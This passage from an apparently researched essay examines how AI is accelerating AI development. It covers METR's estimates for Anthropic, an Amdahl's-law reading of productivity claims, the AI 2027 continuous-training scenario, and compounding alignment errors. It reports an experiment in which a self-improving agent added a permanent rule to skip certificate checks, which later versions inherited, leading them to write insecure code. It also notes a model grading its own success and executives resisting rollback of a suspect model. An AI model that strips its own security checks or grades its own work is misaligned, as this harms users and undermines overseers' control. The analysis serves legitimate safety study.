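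The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

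Anthropic's employees perceived a far larger change. Those who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. One way to reconcile this with a doubling of progress is Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark also discuss. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $s = 12$, the whole job becomes twice as fast when $f$ is about 0.55. On that reading, AI greatly speeds up a little over half of the work, and the rest limits the overall speedup. Favaro and Clark give the example of human code review, which can't keep up with the code engineers now produce. The employees may also have overestimated their productivity.

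This acceleration contradicts any forecast that heavy use of AI in AI development would already be making models worse. It doesn't refute Heusser, whose argument is about what happens after people leave the process, because METR found that people still control it. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Heusser's argument may be tested soon. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

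### The forecast of a model that never finishes training

*AI 2027* includes a loop of this kind, in which OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously from January 2027. Each day, the company updates the weights on data that the previous day's version produced and other software evaluated and filtered. At Olmo 3's pace of about 1,000 seconds per update, a day would contain 86 updates, so Agent-2 falls between an offline pipeline and a fully online loop. Part of this forecast came true early. By March 2026, Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours, although Composer is a coding product rather than a model that runs AI research.

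The scenario also gives figures for the speed of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and growth in computing power for the rest. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, by a factor of $m$, overall progress speeds up by a factor of $(m+1)/2$.

| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Implied speed of all progress |
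|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |

METR's 1.9 is close to the scenario's January 2027 figure, three months early. But METR credits AI with only about 80% of the increase, which leaves a factor of 1.72 and implies that algorithmic progress was about 2.4 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.6 if it starts from 1.4, the estimate that includes all developers, and that is close to the scenario's figure for early 2026. On these data, Anthropic could be slightly ahead of the scenario or well behind it. Mowshowitz, who uses the higher estimate, thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario.

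The forecasters deserve some credit, but not for precision. They said from the start that events in 2027 could move up to five times faster or slower than in their story. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. This extrapolation assumes that every round makes the next one better, while the photocopy argument assumes that every round makes it worse, but the effect of a round can change. In R-Zero, the loop in which a model wrote its own mathematics problems, scores rose for three rounds and then fell.

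### What changes at the scale of AI research

The grader matters as much here as it does within a training run, and it is usually weaker. A program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues divide that task into deciding what deserves judging and then judging the results. Better graders help only with the second part. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude decided what counted as success.

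Speed matters less for now, because the weeks between new models leave far more time for testing than the minutes between updates in a single run. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, about one every six weeks. Testing may still not give a timely answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

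Errors can compound across models as well as across updates. Clark's calculation, which The Decoder reports, starts with an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate. After 50 generations its accuracy is 0.999^50, or about 95%, and after 500 it is about 61%. 500 generations would take 58 years at one every six weeks, but 16 months at Agent-2's pace of one a day. This assumes that nobody corrects earlier errors. With regular correction, the total error could level off, as it can within a run.

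That correction isn't automatic, even when a developer trains the next model from scratch. Retraining removes whatever existed only in the old weights, but the code, instructions and test environments can stay. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with an agent that could rewrite both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Some of its practice tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had issued, so the agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks.

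Some advantages of online learning do not extend to this loop. Training on its own current answers helps a model keep old abilities, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier weights to preserve. Fresh evidence is still an advantage if the AI system or its supervisors act on it, because experimental results can contradict the system's predictions.

Returning to an earlier model is also harder. Within a training run, a developer can restore an earlier checkpoint and lose only some computing time. But in the *AI 2027* scenario, when the safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, the executives hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.
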